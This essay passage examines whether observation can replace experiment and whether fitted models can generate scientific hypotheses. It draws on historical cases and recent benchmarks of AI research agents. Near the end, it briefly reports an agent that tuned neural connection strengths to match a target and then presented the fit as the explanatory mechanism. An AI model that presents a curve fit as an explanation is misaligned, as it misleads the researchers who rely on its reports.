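Cleland also explains why such traces are common. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, pumice and gases, and a small part of this debris is enough to show that it happened. Predicting an eruption is much harder, because many conditions have to be right for one to occur. Similarly, a murderer who wants to hide a shooting must remove every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin separately, even though not firing would have prevented them all. The philosopher David Lewis called this the asymmetry of overdetermination. Cleland argues that historical scientists make use of the many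 traces events leave, while experimenters have to control many conditions because what they set up is only part of the cause of the result. Cleland concludes that neither method is inferior.

*Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) replies that this conclusion doesn't follow. The present may contain enough traces to settle what happened even though nobody can settle it from the evidence they have. That seems right, and Cleland accepts that traces fade and sometimes disappear. Unlike an experimenter, who can repeat a test that gives an unclear result, a geologist may have to hope that other traces have survived.

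Historical scientists also depend on experiments done by others. Geologists could interpret shocked quartz partly because they had seen it at nuclear test sites and produced it in laboratories. Computer simulations are a poor substitute for experiments because they only work out the consequences of what somebody put into them. Cleland mentions early climate models that indicated a completely frozen Earth could never thaw, because the modellers had left out volcanoes, which would go on releasing carbon dioxide until the planet warmed.

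### Starlight and the eclipse of 1919

Astronomers can sometimes test a prediction by observation alone. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, implied that starlight grazing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, or about a two-thousandth of a degree. A calculation based on Newton's theory gave half as much, 0.87 arcseconds, and it was also possible that light didn't bend at all.

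Stars near the sun are normally invisible, but on 29 May 1919 the moon covered the sun as the sun passed in front of a bright star cluster. Two British expeditions photographed the stars and compared their positions with photographs taken when the sun was elsewhere in the sky. At Sobral in Brazil, a small backup telescope gave a deflection of 1.98 arcseconds, with a probable error of 0.12. The telescope on Príncipe, off West Africa, gave 1.61, with a probable error of 0.30. The main telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, but the astronomers discounted it because its images were blurred, probably because the sun had heated a mirror. Some later critics suspected them of favouring Einstein. In 1979, researchers remeasured the blurred plates with modern equipment and got 1.55.

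The comparison closely resembles Mill's method of difference, since the stars were the same and the main change was the position of the sun. Confounding was also unlikely, because the date of an eclipse depends on the orbits of the Earth and the moon, which have nothing to do with where distant stars appear. But the astronomers needed a theory to know that such a tiny shift was worth looking for.

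### Two water companies

Many doctors in the early nineteenth century blamed cholera on bad air. McCormick (2026) points out in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* that this theory fitted the data well. Foul smells, damp, sewage and low ground predicted outbreaks, and cleaning up often improved people's health. William Farr, a government statistician, found a simple formula based on a district's height above the Thames that closely matched the deaths in London's 1849 epidemic. But low-lying districts also tended to have dirtier water, so Farr's curve was equally consistent with the theory that people caught cholera from drinking water.

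The London doctor John Snow, who held that theory, found a better comparison in 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same part of south London, often to houses in the same street. The Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream in 1852, away from most of the city's sewage. The Southwark and Vauxhall company still took its water from the Thames at Battersea. Snow visited houses where people had died and asked which company supplied them. Many residents didn't know, so he tested the water for salt. The Southwark and Vauxhall water contained about forty times as much as the Lambeth water. The figures below are his for the first seven weeks of the epidemic.

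| Water company | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |

Researchers call this a natural experiment, meaning that circumstances outside their control assigned the treatment more or less independently of everything else that affects the outcome. Snow only had to do one division for each company. The hard part was finding the comparison and showing that it was fair, which he did by noting that both companies served rich and poor people, in both large and small houses.

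The comparison wasn't perfectly fair. Snow mentioned that owners or occupiers had chosen between the companies when the two competed for customers, and those choices weren't random. But the death rate was more than eight times higher in one group than in the other. A confounder would have to differ enormously between neighbouring houses to produce such a gap, so Snow's conclusion could tolerate some imperfection in the comparison. A researcher looking for a 5% difference would need a much fairer one.

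### Checking the answers

These examples are famous because they turned out to be right, so they are weak evidence of how often observation succeeds. A better test is to take a question that a randomised experiment has already answered and check whether observational methods reach the same answer.

The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, describe his study and redo it with modern tools. An American programme offered up to a year of job training to people with very poor prospects, such as former prisoners and drug addicts, and randomly assigned about half the participants to a control group. LaLonde's sample of men had 297 who got the training and 425 who didn't. Comparing the two groups showed that training raised 1978 earnings by about $886.

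LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys and applied the statistical adjustments that economists relied on at the time. The results varied widely, and many implied that training had greatly reduced earnings. The groups were already very different before the training. In 1975, men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 on average, compared with $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other.

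In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba studied a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record. The experimental estimate of the benefit for this subset was $1,794, and they came close to it by comparing the trainees only with similar men from the surveys. Imbens and Xu tried ten methods on the same data, several of which used machine learning. Before adjustment, the trainees earned $8,497 less than the men in the first survey. After adjustment, several methods gave estimates near $1,794. With the second survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420.

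Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, using the same methods to estimate the training's effect on earnings in 1975. The true effect was zero, because the training hadn't happened yet. Every method applied to the survey data found a large negative effect. This might only mean that earnings in 1975, which the test had to leave out of the adjustment, were an important confounder, but it might also mean that the trainees differed from the other men in some way nobody had recorded. The good match in the first survey may therefore have been partly luck, and Imbens and Xu think it may have given researchers false confidence.

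### Five thousand facts about each user

Facebook has far more data than LaLonde's successors had, but observational estimates made with it can still be badly wrong. Its advertisers often run randomised experiments in which some users can't see a particular advertisement. In 2019 Brett Gordon and colleagues compared 15 such experiments with observational estimates. In half of them, the observational estimate of the increase in purchases was off by a factor of three or more.

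In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the comparison with 663 experiments, about 7.9 billion records and more than 5,000 facts about each user. They set aside the experiments' control groups and looked only at people who were eligible to see an advertisement, some of whom didn't see it, for example because they spent less time on the site. They used two deep learning methods to adjust for differences between the people who saw the advertisement and those who didn't. The simpler method, matching, compares users whom a network rated as about equally likely to see the advertisement. Double machine learning also uses a network that predicts who will respond. The table gives the median percentage by which advertisements seemed to increase each kind of response.

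| Response | Experiment | Matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Both methods usually came closer to the truth than a plain comparison of people who had seen the advertisement with people who hadn't, but they were still very wrong. Gordon and colleagues believe this is "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem'". Facebook's software holds an auction for each advertising space, and the outcome depends partly on the estimated chance that the user will respond at that moment. Facebook doesn't keep most of the information used in each auction, so even a very flexible network can't adjust for it.

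The errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already shown interest. Gordon and colleagues suspect that targeting interested people adds a bias that is harder to remove.

### Hormones and drug trials

The best-known failure comes from medicine. In the 1990s large observational studies, including one of American nurses, found about 40% less heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause, and many doctors recommended hormones partly for that reason. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to a combination of two hormones or a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial in July 2002, after an average of about five years, because the risks outweighed the benefits. Heart disease was 29% more common in the hormone group, or about seven extra cases a year for every 10,000 women.

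Confounding, the usual explanation, probably accounts for part of the difference, since women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier. But in 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as if they came from a trial. Earlier analyses had compared women who were taking hormones with women who weren't. That tends to miss heart attacks soon after women start, because the nurses reported their hormone use only every two years. Hernán and colleagues instead compared women who had just started with similar women who hadn't, and followed both groups from that point. They estimated that the women who started had a 42% higher risk in the first two years, though with a wide margin of error, and about the same risk as the others over the whole period. So the earlier analyses had partly measured a different effect from the trial.

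This approach, known as target trial emulation, has since become popular. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), part of a project called RCT-DUPLICATE, Wang and Schneeweiss used insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials, two of which were still running. The correlation between their estimated effects and those in the trials was 0.82. For the 16 trials that the records allowed them to copy most closely, it was 0.93, though they chose this group after seeing the results. A follow-up by Heyard and colleagues, *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, linked much of the remaining disagreement to three features of the trials: treatments that began in hospital, where insurance claims don't record them; requirements that patients stop their existing drugs at the start; and drugs that took a long time to work.

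Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 comparisons between randomised trials and their emulations from 49 studies, mostly of drugs. The correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.58, but it rose to 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the emulation matched the trial most closely. In 79% of all pairs, the two results differed by no more than chance would explain. Some of the failures are easy to understand. For example, two emulations used records of patients who were 98.8% men, although only 66% of the patients in the trial were men.

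These figures may make observational studies look more reliable than they are, because every emulation in the review came after the trial had published its result. Researchers who know the answer can make choices that lead towards it, even unintentionally, or leave a failed attempt unpublished. Wang, Tang and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of 16 observational studies published before the corresponding trials. It found that the studies markedly overestimated the benefits. Older comparisons that didn't require observational studies to imitate a trial were also less encouraging. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* covers 29 reviews and reports little difference on average, but statistically significant differences in opposite directions in 17.6% of cases. In *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, Vart (2026) objects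 to the word "emulation" because no analysis of existing records can recreate random assignment or keep patients from knowing which treatment they got.

Why some people got the treatment and others didn't seems to matter more than the amount of data or the sophistication of the method. Neither of those separates the successes from the failures, since Snow succeeded with division and deep learning on billions of records failed. A water pipe laid years earlier had little to do with who was otherwise likely to catch cholera, whereas Facebook's software picks people partly because they are likely to respond. Imbens and Xu give another favourable example, a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that measured how the size of a prize affected later earnings. It passed the placebo test, which used the players' earnings in the six years before they won. In medicine, it also helps to study the same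 kind of patients, treatment and outcome as the trial.

Researchers can check some of this without running an experiment. A failed placebo test is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but passing one is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because a confounder might affect the outcome of interest and not the placebo outcome.

### Three frames of a falling apple

All these researchers were human, and a much better reasoner might learn more from the same observations. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a strong version of this claim in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*, in which humanity works out the physics of another universe from a few pictures sent through flickering stars. He also wrote that in our own universe, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

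titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, disputed this in 2023. titotal grants that such a mind could learn a lot very quickly. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the patterns on its skin shift in a way that suggests a solid object in three dimensions. But after that, further frames add less and less.

Even constant acceleration would be hard to establish from three frames, since a parabola fits any three heights and only a fourth frame could show that it was wrong.

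Newton's law of gravitation is much further out of reach, because it says that all masses attract each other. Under this law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move towards the other by about a quarter of the radius of a hydrogen atom in one second. If a pixel covers a millimetre, that movement is some 75 million times too small to see, and even a faint draught would move the apples far more. The video would look the same if the force came from the ground, or if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship. It also can't show how gravity changes with distance. One metre further down, gravity is about three parts in ten million stronger under Newton's law, and would be about five parts in ten million stronger if it weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square.

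titotal goes a little too far in suggesting that the two apples would be evidence against Newton. A theory with a very weak attraction predicts the same video as a theory with none, so the video favours neither, although the theory with none is simpler. titotal also reveals that the pictures of an apple and some grass that accompany the argument are computer-generated. The software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could have deduced from them which law was true.

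Yudkowsky's best argument is that the limit on what can be learned from data is very high. Each bit can at most be expected to rule out half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and a photograph contains millions of bits, far more than it takes to write down the basic laws of physics. He is right that this limit is far above anything people achieve, but data often fall far short of it. As titotal says, we would learn almost nothing from a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on.

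Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. If the program for relativity is 100 bits longer than the one for Newton's theory, the odds against relativity are about 10³⁰ to 1 before the first frame. If both theories predict the same three frames, seeing those frames doesn't change the odds. The claim is therefore true only in the sense that the reasoner could write relativity down, which it could already do before the apple fell. The apple would give it no reason to take relativity more seriously than before.

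titotal concludes that even a superintelligence would need "the actual experiments". The history of gravity supports something weaker. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between lead balls in a laboratory, with heavy weights and a delicate balance that he shielded from draughts. But Newton had found his law largely from the motions of the planets and the moon, and the early evidence for relativity came from the orbit of Mercury and the eclipse. Planets move through almost empty space around one dominant mass, so nature had already removed most of the disturbances that an experimenter would have had to control. An ideal reasoner with good telescope records might well have reached relativity much sooner than Einstein did.

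### Would seeing more be enough?

A defender of the ideal reasoner could suppose that it observes more than an apple. The proof that observation doesn't determine the effects of interventions relies on hidden causes, and a reasoner that saw every process in enough detail would have less reason to suspect any. It might learn the laws of physics and use them to calculate what a pill would do.

McCormick thinks this kind of hope is partly right. More data help if they come from new circumstances or from instruments that get closer to the hidden causes. More data of the same kind don't help, even if each record contains thousands of measurements, because those measurements usually vary together in a few familiar ways. Many mechanisms can produce the same results in all the familiar cases but different results in unfamiliar ones. Preferring the simplest mechanism may be sensible, but McCormick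 regards that preference as an additional assumption that scientists should state and test.

McCormick illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed plants that had round yellow peas with plants that had wrinkled green ones, then bred from the hybrids. Of every 16 peas in the next generation, on average 9 are round and yellow, 3 are round and green, 3 are wrinkled and yellow, and 1 is wrinkled and green. Mendel explained this by hidden factors that each plant inherits from both parents. But tossing two weighted coins would produce the same proportions if one came up "round" three quarters of the time and the other came up "yellow" three quarters of the time. Counting more peas from this generation wouldn't show which explanation is right.

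Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant distinguishes Mendel's theory from the coins. Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the coins still give 9, 3, 3 and 1. McCormick trained a small neural network 60 times, from different random starting points, on simulated offspring of the hybrids, and used each version to predict the result of a cross of this kind. Even versions that predicted ordinary offspring about equally well gave different results. The average distance from their mean prediction was 0.095. It fell to 0.029 when the training data included other crosses, with labels to identify them. This drop is unsurprising, because the new data included the cross being predicted. But a larger network would still have needed those data.

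Mendel got his ratios by opening pea flowers and moving the pollen by hand. Someone who only watched a field of peas would have had trouble finding these ratios. Peas normally fertilise themselves, and by Mendel's rules this halves the share of hybrids for any one trait in each generation. After ten generations, fewer than one plant in a thousand is still a hybrid for that trait, and almost every plant has offspring like itself.

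## Where do hypotheses come from, and can fitting supply them?

Mendel counted round and wrinkled peas, but he never saw a hidden factor. He had to think of hidden factors before he could check whether they would produce the ratios he had counted. Curve fitting begins after someone has thought of a hypothesis. A program told to fit a straight line will return the best straight line, never a parabola, even when every straight line fits badly.

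Someone or something has to set the hypothesis space before fitting can select from it. A statistician may do this by writing down a formula with unknown parameters. An engineer who designs a neural network allows a far larger range of functions, and gradient descent chooses among them. The history of astronomy is a useful test of whether a large enough space would already contain every good idea. A simple program can find one of astronomy's most famous laws, but the theory that explained the law seems to need something more.

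### From Kepler's laws to Newton's

Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year. In the late 1970s Pat Langley wrote a program called BACON that could rediscover the law from a table of distances and periods, using a few simple rules. If two columns rise together, BACON divides one by the other. If one rises as the other falls, it multiplies them. It stops when it reaches a column that stays constant. Here D is the distance, in multiples of the Earth's, and P is the period in years.

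| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides them. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies D/P by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. Kepler had looked for a pattern among the orbits for more than twenty years before he published this one in 1619. But Langley had given the program the right two columns and a hypothesis space made of products and ratios.

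Newton explained the law with a quantity that appears in none of these columns, which is force. A body that moves in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². Kepler's third law says that T² = cr³ for some constant c, so for a circular orbit

acceleration = 4π²r / (cr³) = (4π²/c) × 1/r²

The algebra is short, but it is worth doing only for someone who already thinks that a circling planet is accelerating and that something must be pulling it.

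Newton also proposed that the same force pulls apples. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is, so its acceleration should be 60², or 3,600, times smaller than the apple's 9.8 metres per second squared, which is about 0.0027. Calculating the moon's acceleration from its distance and its period of 27.3 days gives the same value. Kepler's laws concerned planets and implied nothing about apples, tides or comets. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and it did.

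The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that Newton's theory slightly contradicts Kepler's laws. Because Jupiter also pulls on the sun, D³/P² should be about a tenth of a percent larger for Jupiter than for a very light planet. A program that reproduced Kepler's laws perfectly would therefore not have found Newton's theory.

### Could regression have found gravity?

Emanuel Derman, a physicist who moved into finance, objects in *The Limitations of Machine Learning in Finding the Laws of Nature* to people who think fitting can supply hypotheses. He says they imagine Newton placing masses at various distances, measuring the forces between them and running a regression. Newton couldn't have measured such tiny forces. He also needed two separate theories, because the inverse-square law gives the pull on a planet but not how the planet responds, for which he needed F = ma. Then he had to invent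 the mathematics to combine them. Derman calls the idea that regression could match this "a wild fantasy", because a program would have to start from Kepler's laws, come up with both theories, work out their consequences and show that these explain Kepler's laws.

A computer can easily work out what orbits a given force produces and compare them with observations, and it doesn't have to use regression to do so. The hard part is coming up with the two theories. Pablo Lemos and colleagues showed in 2022 how far fitting can get with help. They trained a neural network on 30 years of data about the sun, planets and large moons, then used symbolic regression to extract Newton's law of gravitation from it. The network inferred the masses from the data, but the researchers had built in F = ma and the rule that every force has an equal and opposite partner, so they supplied one of Derman's two theories.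 The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues, which had no such help, predicted positions very well but did not base its predictions on force.

Derman's account of Newton also somewhat understates the role of experiment. Newton did test ideas about gravity. For example, he swung pendulums filled with gold, glass, salt and wheat to check that weight is proportional to mass whatever the material. But he didn't get the idea of a force that acts across empty space from those experiments.

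### Abduction and conjecture

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the step that introduces a new idea "abduction". Someone observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and concludes that there is some reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. In Peirce's example, someone finds fish fossils far inland and supposes that the sea once covered the land. People still have to test a hypothesis reached this way.

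Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the hypothesis already appears in the middle of this reasoning. The pattern describes how to recognise a guess worth pursuing, but the guess has to come from somewhere else. Peirce thought it came from instinct, and that evolution had given people some feeling for how nature works. He remarked that there are trillions of possible hypotheses about any phenomenon, yet physicists tend to hit on roughly the right one after a dozen guesses at most.

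Popper thought there was no logical method for having new ideas. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he left the question of their origin to psychology. In his view, scientists make bold conjectures and then try hard to refute them. This helps the defender of machine learning, because if origins don't matter, a hypothesis from a neural network has the same standing as one from a dream, though it still has to survive the tests. But Popper's view doesn't solve Peirce's problem. Nobody can test trillions of hypotheses, so a useful source has to produce good ones fairly often.

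### Choosing between families of curves

Statisticians do have a method for part of the problem, choosing among hypothesis spaces that somebody has already written down. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought it to their colleagues' attention in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994). Philosophers had long wondered why anyone should prefer a simple curve that misses the points slightly to a complicated one that hits them. Forster and Sober answered with a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which implies that the simpler family of curves can be expected to predict new data better.

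A curve that fits existing readings more closely can predict new ones less accurately. Suppose 20 readings come from a straight line plus random noise with a variance of 0.5. A line has 2 parameters, and a quintic, a curve with powers of x up to the fifth, has 6. On the readings used for fitting, the total squared error averages (20 − 2) × 0.5 = 9 for the best line and (20 − 6) × 0.5 = 7 for the best quintic, because the extra parameters also fit some of the noise. On 20 new readings at the same values of x, the noise is different, so the error averages (20 + 2) × 0.5 = 11 for the line and (20 + 6) × 0.5 = 13 for the quintic.

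Each parameter thus makes a fit look better than it is by twice the noise variance. Akaike's criterion corrects for this. For n readings with bell-curve noise, a family with k parameters whose best member has a squared error of RSS gets the score

n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

and the lowest score wins. If somebody fits 20 real readings and finds an RSS of 10 for the line and 8 for the quintic, the scores are

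line: 20 ln(10/20) + 4 = −9.9

quintic: 20 ln(8/20) + 12 = −6.3

The line therefore has the better score. The quintic would have needed an error below 6.7 to make up for its extra parameters. With 200 readings and the same average error per reading, the quintic would have the better score, −171.3 against −134.6 for the line, because noise alone is unlikely to produce such an improvement over so many readings.

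The criterion can rank only the families that someone enters. If the readings follow a wave, it will pick the better of two wrong families, and the scores won't reveal the mistake. The criterion also estimates accuracy on new data from the same source, not accuracy after an intervention. The three stories about the clinic's pill each have three adjustable numbers and fit the records perfectly, so they get the same score.

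Someone could also cheat by finding the quintic that best fits the data and entering that single curve as its own family. The curve has no adjustable parameters left, so k = 0 and its score is −18.3, which beats both legitimate entries. The score is therefore valid only if people choose the families without tailoring them to the data. Forster and Sober discuss this way of cheating at length.

### Predicting and explaining afterwards

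For the same reason, scientists give more credit to a hypothesis that someone stated before seeing the data. Suppose a researcher tests 20 factors that have no effect on some disease, and counts a result as significant if chance would produce it at most 5% of the time. A factor named in advance has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The researcher can then write a paper that presents that factor as the original hypothesis. The psychologist Norbert Kerr called this "HARKing" in 1998, short for hypothesising after the results are known.

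Philosophers have disagreed about whether timing matters. In the nineteenth century William Whewell thought that successful predictions were especially strong evidence, while Mill replied that they mainly impress the uninformed. Mill had a point, since the probability of the data under a theory doesn't depend on when somebody thought of the theory. The slow turning of Mercury's orbit had puzzled astronomers for more than fifty years before Einstein accounted for the part they couldn't explain, 43 arcseconds per century. His explanation still counted strongly in favour of general relativity, because the theory contained no number that he could have adjusted to get 43. The strength of the evidence seems to depend on how much freedom people had to fit the hypothesis to the data, and whether the hypothesis came before the data is a rough guide to that.

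Machine learning has its own version of this rule, which is to judge a network on data held back from the fitting. This protects less well than it seems to if engineers try hundreds of designs and keep the one that does best on the held-back data. A further difficulty with language models is that their training text describes most famous discoveries, so a model that seems to discover the inverse-square law may only be repeating it.

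### Could data replace theory?

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued in *The End of Theory* that scientists could stop proposing hypotheses. With enough data, he wrote, they could rely on correlation alone. He offered Google as a model because it ranked web pages without any theory of what makes a page good.

*The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) traces the same idea through more sober writing. A 2019 report from the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute described the usual way to apply machine learning in science as looking for patterns while ignoring existing knowledge and where the data came from. Some philosophers who accept this picture conclude that machine learning will transform science, and others that it can't be real science. Andrews rejects the picture because no inference from observed cases to unobserved ones works without background assumptions.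 In machine learning, people bring these in when they formulate the problem, collect and clean the data, design and train the model, and decide how to evaluate it. Researchers who try to do without theory still make assumptions, but stop examining them, and so mistake quirks of their data for discoveries.

To track influenza, Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, according to David Lazer and colleagues (2014). Some of the matches were terms about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. The correlation was real, but the engineers removed these terms because they knew that basketball doesn't cause flu. Even so, in early 2013 the service's estimate of flu-related visits to doctors was more than twice the official figure.

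Machine learning's successes also rely on theory. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, compares related proteins from many species because parts of a protein that touch tend to evolve together. It also learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

Andrews is right that theory-free learning doesn't exist, but also denies that some inferences rely on theory more than others, which is harder to accept. Someone who fits a quintic assumes less than someone who fits a line, and designing a network around only the assumption that neighbouring pixels matter takes much less theory than using Newton's laws. So a weaker version of Anderson's claim still holds, that a flexible enough program can find a pattern none of its designers had in mind. It takes further work to find out whether the pattern means anything.

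### Formulas and mechanisms

Language models complicate the idea of a fixed hypothesis space. During training, gradient descent selects among functions that predict text. The trained model can then write any formula or theory that words and symbols can express, including ones no engineer listed. Only experiments can show whether it writes good ones, and researchers have tested this most thoroughly with formulas.

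Formula discovery is older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes genetic programming, an approach from the early 1990s that became one of the most successful for symbolic regression, and a 2009 system by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson that recovered conservation laws from recordings of moving objects. In September 2026, a team at the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo published a method called GraphED, which found formulas for how alloy steel, lithium metal and rubber deform. 陈 (2026), in *把公式画成“图”，AI自动发现固体材料本构定律*, reports that these formulas outperformed the ones engineers had used before. The team designed templates to exclude formulas that make no physical sense, so people still shaped the space the program searched.

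Systems built on language models have improved quickly. In 2025 *LLM-SRBench* presented 239 problems, some of which disguise familiar physical formulas by rearranging them, and the best system recovered the exact formula in only 31.5%. A group at Tsinghua University has since built SRHarness, which gives a language model tools for fitting and searching and keeps a lasting record of the formulas it has tried. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* that SRHarness reached 93.7% on the disguised formulas. When the researchers removed the variable names and scientific background, it still reached 73.0%. These results suggest that background knowledge helps, but that the system can also work from the numbers alone.

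Finding a formula is different from finding the mechanism behind it. One definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* describes mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce certain changes. Kepler's third law is a formula, while Newton's force acting on a planet is part of a mechanism. The Tsinghua group's second test, *MechBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), addresses this distinction. The researchers altered 16 families of known mechanisms from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science so that a model couldn't recite answers from a textbook. An AI agent sees only observations and some background, and has to give both the formula and the mechanism behind it. The researchers check the mechanism by using it to calculate a hidden quantity that the formula alone can't determine, such as the acceleration of a planet.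 They also removed problems in which a rival mechanism would produce the same observations.

机器之心 reports that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol found the right formula in 28 of 80 problems and the right mechanism in 11. With GPT-6 Astra, the figures rose to 58 and 38. When GPT-6 Astra had the right formula, it still missed part of the mechanism 43% of the time. Agents that received the correct formula at the start still got fewer than half of the mechanisms right, so finding the formula wasn't the only obstacle.

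This supports Derman's view that getting from Kepler to Newton is harder than getting to Kepler, but it doesn't support the view that machines can't do it. A mechanism has more parts to get wrong than a formula, so some gap between the two scores was likely. The reported results include no human scores for comparison. The number of correct mechanisms more than tripled from one model to the next.

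Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, tested hypotheses written in ordinary language. They took mechanisms from 244 scientific papers and used them to generate results for the conditions recorded in 150 real datasets. An agent analysed the data and wrote a hypothesis. A separate model then used only that hypothesis to predict whether an outcome would rise, fall or stay the same under conditions the agent had not seen. On the hard problems, the predictions were right 51% of the time with hypotheses from the best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 83% with a correct description of the mechanism and 40% with a description of a different mechanism. In a smaller test, giving agents a summary of the patterns in the data improved their scores by 10 percentage points. So agents fail partly because they overlook patterns and partly because they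 can't explain the ones they have.

Good predictions can come from a poor explanation. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes 28 attempts by AI agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a simulation. In eight, the agent's result looked right, but the reasoning behind it failed when conditions changed. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap between prediction and explanation across 26 research problems from fields such as neuroscience and plasma physics. Mechanisms proposed by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 47.4% for predictive accuracy, close to the 48.8% scored by those human scientists had found. But when judges assessed whether the mechanisms could explain further facts, the human ones scored 69.7%, Claude Fable 5.1's 42.4% and GPT-6 Astra's 29.4%. In one problem about how worms forage, an agent adjusted the strength of some connections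 between nerve cells until the output matched the target, then presented the result as the mechanism.

The comparison somewhat favours people, because Geng and colleagues based many of the questions on what human scientists had already worked out, and each agent had only four hours. The scores also depended on what the agents were trying to find out. Claude Fable 5.1 did much better when the researchers included the questions in the instructions for two of the problems. Geng and colleagues point out that scientists who meet a new phenomenon don't have a list of questions like this.

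*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that agents also often failed to recognise their best ideas, submitting worse laws than others they had tried. Some researchers are trying to make the hypothesis space itself adjustable. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) describes a system that revises its family of models when experiments show that the family is inadequate. Its success depended more on asking the right question about the structure of what it was studying than on taking more measurements.

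### Research ideas that look good on paper

Choosing what to study is more open-ended than explaining a given set of data. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to each write a proposal on one of seven topics. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and another program gave all the proposals a similar style. Reviewers who didn't know which proposals were the machine's gave its ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the experts'. They rated the machine's ideas slightly lower for feasibility, though that difference could have been chance.

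The experts may not have offered their best work. Most of them thought of an idea on the spot, and they typically rated it as about average for them. The machine also repeated itself, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic were distinct.

The same researchers then had the ideas carried out, and published the results in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned each of 43 experts an idea from a person or from the machine, and each expert spent over 100 hours doing the experiments and writing a short paper. The work then went through a new round of blind review. Scores fell for both kinds of idea, but significantly more for the machine's, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. So the first study had partly measured how good the ideas sounded. Both studies used a 2024 model and covered one field of computer science, so they don't show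 how current models would do. But they do show that reading proposals isn't enough to judge a source of hypotheses.

### Proofs and laboratories

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that a fitted system can come up with something new. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. It implies that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question can't, on most random inputs, use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. In November 2026 a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the conjecture on the third day of a run. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, reports that the proof-checking program Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have read through and understood it.

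Two people had supplied the conjecture, but nobody knew a proof, so the system had to find one. Finding a proof involves guessing which intermediate statements might be true and useful, which is a kind of conjecture in Popper's sense. So it is no longer plausible that a system trained by adjusting parameters can only return ideas people have already had.

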